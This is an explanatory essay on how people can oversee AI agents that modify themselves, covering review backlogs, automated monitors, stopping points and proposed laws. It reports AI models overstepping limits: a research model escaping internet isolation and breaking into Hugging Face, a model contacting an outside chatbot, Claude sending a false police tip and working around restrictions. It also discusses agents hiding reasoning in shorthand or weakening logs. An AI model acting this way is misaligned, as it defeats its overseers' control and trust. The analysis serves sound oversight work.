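In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, argues that AI research speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. Human review does not speed up to match. OpenAI has put 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Its training runs also involve large numbers of actions that nobody reviews individually.

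Suppose an agent makes 200 changes to itself each day and its engineers can review 100. After thirty days, 3,000 changes remain unreviewed. If the engineers review them in order, they won't reach the newest one for another thirty days. Requiring review before a change runs would limit the agent to 100 changes a day. Without that requirement, the agent runs thousands of unreviewed changes, and later changes may depend on them.

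The engineers could instead review a random half of the changes and let the rest through. If their review catches 80% of the harmful changes they read, the share of harmful changes that pass is:

1 − (share reviewed × share caught) = 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6

If one change in a hundred is harmful, the agent makes 60 harmful changes in thirty days, and 36 of them pass review. If the engineers read every change, 12 would still pass. If the agent doubles its output to 400 changes a day, the same engineers can read only a quarter of them, and 80% of the harmful ones pass. At 800 changes a day, 90% pass. Anthropic has already found human code review to be a bottleneck.

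### Four ways to reduce the backlog

The simplest remedy is to slow the agent to 100 changes a day. The engineers can then read every change, and only 20% of the harmful ones pass. The agent also makes half as many harmful changes, so 6 pass in thirty days instead of 36. However, the company loses half of the useful improvements, which it may not want to give up if it has close competitors.

The engineers could also review related changes in pairs. If a pair takes as long to read as a single change, they can cover all 200. They will probably read less carefully, but they will still do better than with random sampling if they catch more than 40% of the harmful changes. If they catch 60%, 24 of the 60 harmful changes pass. They may also notice two changes that do harm only in combination. But if they reject a whole pair whenever one change is bad, they will lose a good change with almost every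 rejection.

In automated review, a program reads every change and sends the suspicious ones to engineers. Suppose it flags 90% of the harmful changes and 40% of the harmless ones. The engineers then receive 81 changes a day, which they have time to read. If they catch 80% of the harmful changes among them, 28% of all harmful changes get through, or about 17 in thirty days. Automated review also takes computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

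People can also stop the agent from editing some parts of itself, such as its permission checks and the tests it has to pass. If this rules out half of all changes and four fifths of the harmful ones, the engineers can read the remaining 100 a day, and only two or three harmful changes get through in thirty days. But the agent can no longer improve the protected parts, and people have to know in advance which parts matter. The agent that looked after a small firm's computers lost its backup rule because of a new memory-search routine, which nobody would have thought to protect.

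| Arrangement | Harmful changes attempted in 30 days | Harmful changes that pass | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review a random half | 60 | 36 | Half of all changes run unread |
| Slow the agent to 100 changes a day | 30 | 6 | Half of the useful improvements |
| Review in pairs | 60 | 24 | Good changes rejected along with bad ones |
| Automated review first | 60 | 17 | Computing power, and reliance on the program |
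| Close some parts to editing | 12 | 2 or 3 | No improvement in the closed parts |

The table treats all harmful changes alike, but some matter more than others. A change that makes the agent's activity logs less complete would lower the engineers' chance of catching each later fault. An ordinary bug may also escape review, but a program that cannot modify itself will not build new versions around it.

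### Changes that become harder to understand

Extra reviewers help only if they can understand what they read. Suppose the engineers have time to read all 200 changes, but the changes have become so complicated that the engineers catch only 40% of the harmful ones. Then 60% of the harmful changes get through, the same share as when the engineers read half of the changes and caught 80% of the harmful ones in that half. Hiring more engineers would have solved the shortage of time, but it would not make the changes easier to understand.

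How well people can understand a change depends on what the agent edits. Engineers can read a new sentence in a prompt and can usually follow a new routine in the scaffold, although Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for every program. They can't read a change to billions of weights in the same way, so overseers have to judge it by how the new version behaves and by the reasoning it writes down as it works.

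OpenAI therefore tests how easy its models are to monitor, both during training and before release. As 日本時事新聞 explains, a model that writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat is easier to monitor than one that does not. Self-modification could remove this advantage without harmful intent. The firm's agent might find that it works faster if it keeps its notes in private shorthand. Its skill and behaviour could stay the same, but the engineer could no longer follow its reasoning. A validation gate would need to test separately whether the reasoning can still be followed.

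One counterargument is that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding which two numbers multiply to give 8,633 takes some effort, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 is correct. The firm's agent might spend a week finding a faster memory-search routine, then supply a proof that the new routine always returns the same notes as the old one. A simple program could check the proof in seconds, and the engineer would not need to understand how the agent had found it.

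This reply is strong when people can state exactly what a change must do. It is much weaker for changes meant to improve an agent's judgement, because nobody can write a complete description of good judgement for a program to check. Looking for harm also differs from checking an answer, because even a hundred good results do not show that a change is safe in situations nobody tried, though a single bad result shows that it is harmful. So checking will probably stay easier than inventing for much of the scaffold, but perhaps not for the weights.

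### Tests that no longer apply

An agent may keep changing while people test it. If a full safety test takes three days and the agent makes 200 changes a day, it will make 600 more changes before the results arrive, and the engineers will approve a version that is no longer running. They could freeze the agent during each test. But if it ran for seven days and then stopped for three, it would lose 30% of its working time, and up to 1,400 changes would still build up between tests. An improvement loop that keeps using old scores may even select a faulty version over a sound one.

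A safeguard can also fail because an agent has become more capable. In July 2026, during a security test, an OpenAI research model got past controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. The model had not modified itself, but the same problem would arise if an agent made itself more capable. After each substantial gain in ability, people would need to retest any safeguard they had trusted because the agent was too weak to defeat it.

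Developers have made some commitments that address this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists among them timetables for testing models before deployment, during training and after deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. The company's stated aspiration is for this to become a full safety case, an organised, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind that the aviation and nuclear industries use.

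This proposal is relevant to self-modification because a safety case has to cover the version about to be trained further, and AI systems now help shape that version. It would be most useful if it required developers to say which changes AI systems had made since the last review and who had tested those changes.

### Overseers that depend on the systems they check

Automated review may be unavoidable. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests that should have had no internet access. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January.

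Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. At one transcript a minute, a person working full time would need about 77 years to review them all. So Anthropic had little choice but to let an AI do most of the reading, and that AI belonged to the same family as the models Anthropic was investigating.

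The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, but four cases are too few to show how reliable the search was. A reviewer that catches only 80% of serious incidents would still find all four about 41% of the time. Developers could learn more by planting faults and counting how many the reviewer finds. If it found 45 of 50, they could be 95% confident that it catches between about 78% and 97% of faults like those.

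Automated review can be worse than random sampling if the reviewer shares the agent's weaknesses. Suppose the reviewer flags only 30% of the harmful changes because it misunderstands the firm's rules in the same way as the agent. If people catch 80% of the harmful changes they read, 76% of all harmful changes pass when people read only what the reviewer flags, compared with 60% when they read a random half of all changes. People would also trust the automated review more, because it had checked every change.

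The engineers could expose the problem by checking a small sample of changes themselves. In both examples, they have time to read about twenty more changes a day, chosen at random from those the reviewing program did not flag. If the program normally flags 90% of harmful changes, the engineers will find one it missed about every 39 days. If it flags only 30%, they will find one about every five days. They could tell from a sudden rise in these finds that the program had stopped working well, but only if they kept sampling when nothing seemed wrong.

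In its August post, OpenAI predicted that models would soon do most security work, "including defending against other models", so that safeguards could improve as fast as capabilities. This plan is sensible if the defending models remain reliable. It is riskier if an agent can edit code or training data that its reviewer also uses, because a single change could affect both. Using a reviewer from another developer would reduce that risk, though models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes.

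Outside assessors offer another check. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports that in November 2026 the company began letting Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. These assessors face the same volume of activity as OpenAI's own staff, so they will probably be more useful for testing the automated reviewers than for reviewing the activity themselves.

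### Stopping points and control of the computers

Developers have two advantages that the backlog example leaves out. Large training runs take time, so people can pause between stages to decide whether to continue. Developers also control the computers that train and run their models, so they can switch off an agent without understanding what it has done to itself.

In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and it put its largest planned run on hold while it tested smaller ones. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety. The immediate reasons were the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have critical cybersecurity abilities. A developer could stop a run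 for just as long to examine a model that AI systems had helped design, although neither of OpenAI's reasons was self-modification.

A pause still depends on whether the developer will accept the delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed some of their work or releases, but neither was stopping. Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

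Stopping points may also get closer together. If a training run takes ninety days, three safety tests of three days each add a tenth to its length. If better algorithms cut the run to nine days, the same tests would double its length, and a company in a hurry would be much more tempted to shorten them. The argument does not apply to changes that need no training run. An agent can rewrite its notes in seconds, and in the experiment by Fan and colleagues a model edited its own weights without any training.

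Control of computing power is useful against every kind of self-modification, as long as the developer has that control. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that the company has built for stopping models in research. The system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also stops output if the system itself fails, so the model does not keep working unsupervised. But nobody can use such a system to stop an open-weight model that other people run on their own machines. DeepSeek, for example, cannot recall the copies of V4-Pro that people have already downloaded.

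### How quickly companies notice and respond

A fast off switch helps only if someone decides to use it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training made limited contact with the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

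Most of the delay came after the alert. A faster switch would hardly have changed the outcome, because 35 seconds is very short compared with two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had said that its teams should pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, at least for alerts of the highest priority. If this alert was in that category, the response took far longer than the target allowed. In two and a half hours, the agent in the backlog example would make about 21 changes to itself.

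Anthropic took far longer to notice a minor incident. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, claiming it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The tip had gone to spam and never reached detectives.

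Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays a report that Anthropic discovered the incident more than two months after it happened, so most of the 81 days passed before the company knew there was anything to report. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the cases it found as having minimal real-world effects. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction when it could not finish a task as given. An agent with the same habit might also work around a restriction on editing itself.

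The difference between 15 minutes and more than two months is probably due largely to where the companies were looking. OpenAI was closely watching one of its most capable models in training, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was doing routine work. OpenAI admitted in August that its monitoring had earlier concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered every use of models with tools. Such monitoring could easily miss an agent that gradually changed itself during ordinary work.

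Neither incident involved self-modification, but both are evidence of how fast people notice and respond, which would matter just as much if the agent had changed itself. They may even make oversight look faster than it would be in that case, because a message to an outside website leaves a clear trace and a small loss of caution after a rewrite might not.

The stages in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, are more relevant to self-modification. OpenAI keeps a new model isolated for research, then lets its staff use it, then releases it to the public. The model must pass a safety review before each move. During the research stage, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm.

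The move to staff use matters most here, because the model can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, and can help write the programs that will produce its successors. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. At this stage, the company relies more on the model's alignment, along with automated checks and monitoring of everything the model does. Staff using its coding agent normally have to run a second program that checks actions that look risky and refers them back to the person in charge.

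OpenAI also describes a monitor for agents that work for long periods. It examines the session as a whole, not just single actions, and can pause the work until the user has reviewed it. This suits self-modification well, since a series of harmless-looking changes may add up to a harmful one. But the user can choose to continue, and someone who has dismissed many false alarms may dismiss the next alarm without much thought.

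### Proposed thresholds

By 2025, several developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, had safety policies that covered the risk of AI improving itself or other AI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a "High" and a "Critical" level for dangerous capabilities. A model at the High level must have safeguards before release. At the Critical level, the company also requires them during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The requirement during development is important for self-modification because an agent could do most of its rewriting before anyone outside the company used it.

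In 2025 a group of researchers proposed four minimum safeguards for companies whose AI agents do much of their AI development. Developers would have to keep understanding the parts of training and testing that matter for safety, even after automating them, detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, promptly tell their governments about emerging catastrophic risks, and protect their software from theft. The first requirement is the most relevant to oversight and the hardest to enforce, because an engineer can sign a summary without knowing whether it is correct.

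The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit research organisation, has started a project on recursive self-improvement with an initial grant of $875,000. It points out that there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* examines how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards.

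Overseers could base the strictness of their rules on how many of the four decisions in the improvement loop an agent makes. If it only proposes changes, ordinary review might be enough. If it also tests them, people could require separate tests that it did not write. The strictest rules would apply once it could choose a new version and put it into operation. Overseers could apply this standard without measuring the agent's intelligence, but they would have to check what people do in practice, because a company can keep a formal approval step long after anyone takes it seriously.

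### Proposed bans

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently prohibit AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. It would also prohibit AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Advanced AI development would stop until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

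Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence limits what a system can do, and its published summary does not mention recursive self-improvement. But its definition of superintelligence includes a system that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. That might cover an agent that is below the limit but could rewrite itself to exceed it. To apply the definition, regulators would have to predict what an agent could become, which is much harder than testing what it can do now. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gives the bill little chance in a Congress that has struggled to agree on far weaker rules.

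In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, Reason magazine reported. Such a ban would target the process itself and might stop it before an agent became dangerous. But lawmakers would have to define recursive self-improvement, and AI companies disagree on what it means. Some use the term whenever AI contributes to improving models, while others reserve it for AI that does the work entirely by itself.

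Under the broad definition, recursive self-improvement has been going on for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Fortune that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026) reports that critics likewise see the approaching milestone mainly as a result of automated coding, not as a sign of disaster. A ban based on this definition would prohibit much of the ordinary software development at AI companies.

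A ban on fully autonomous improvement would not apply to a company whose engineers approved every change without reading it, even though their approval would provide no oversight. A more useful law would specify what the person approving a successor must be able to do. For example, it could require tests that the agent neither wrote nor ran, enough time to examine the results, and a working way to restore the previous version.
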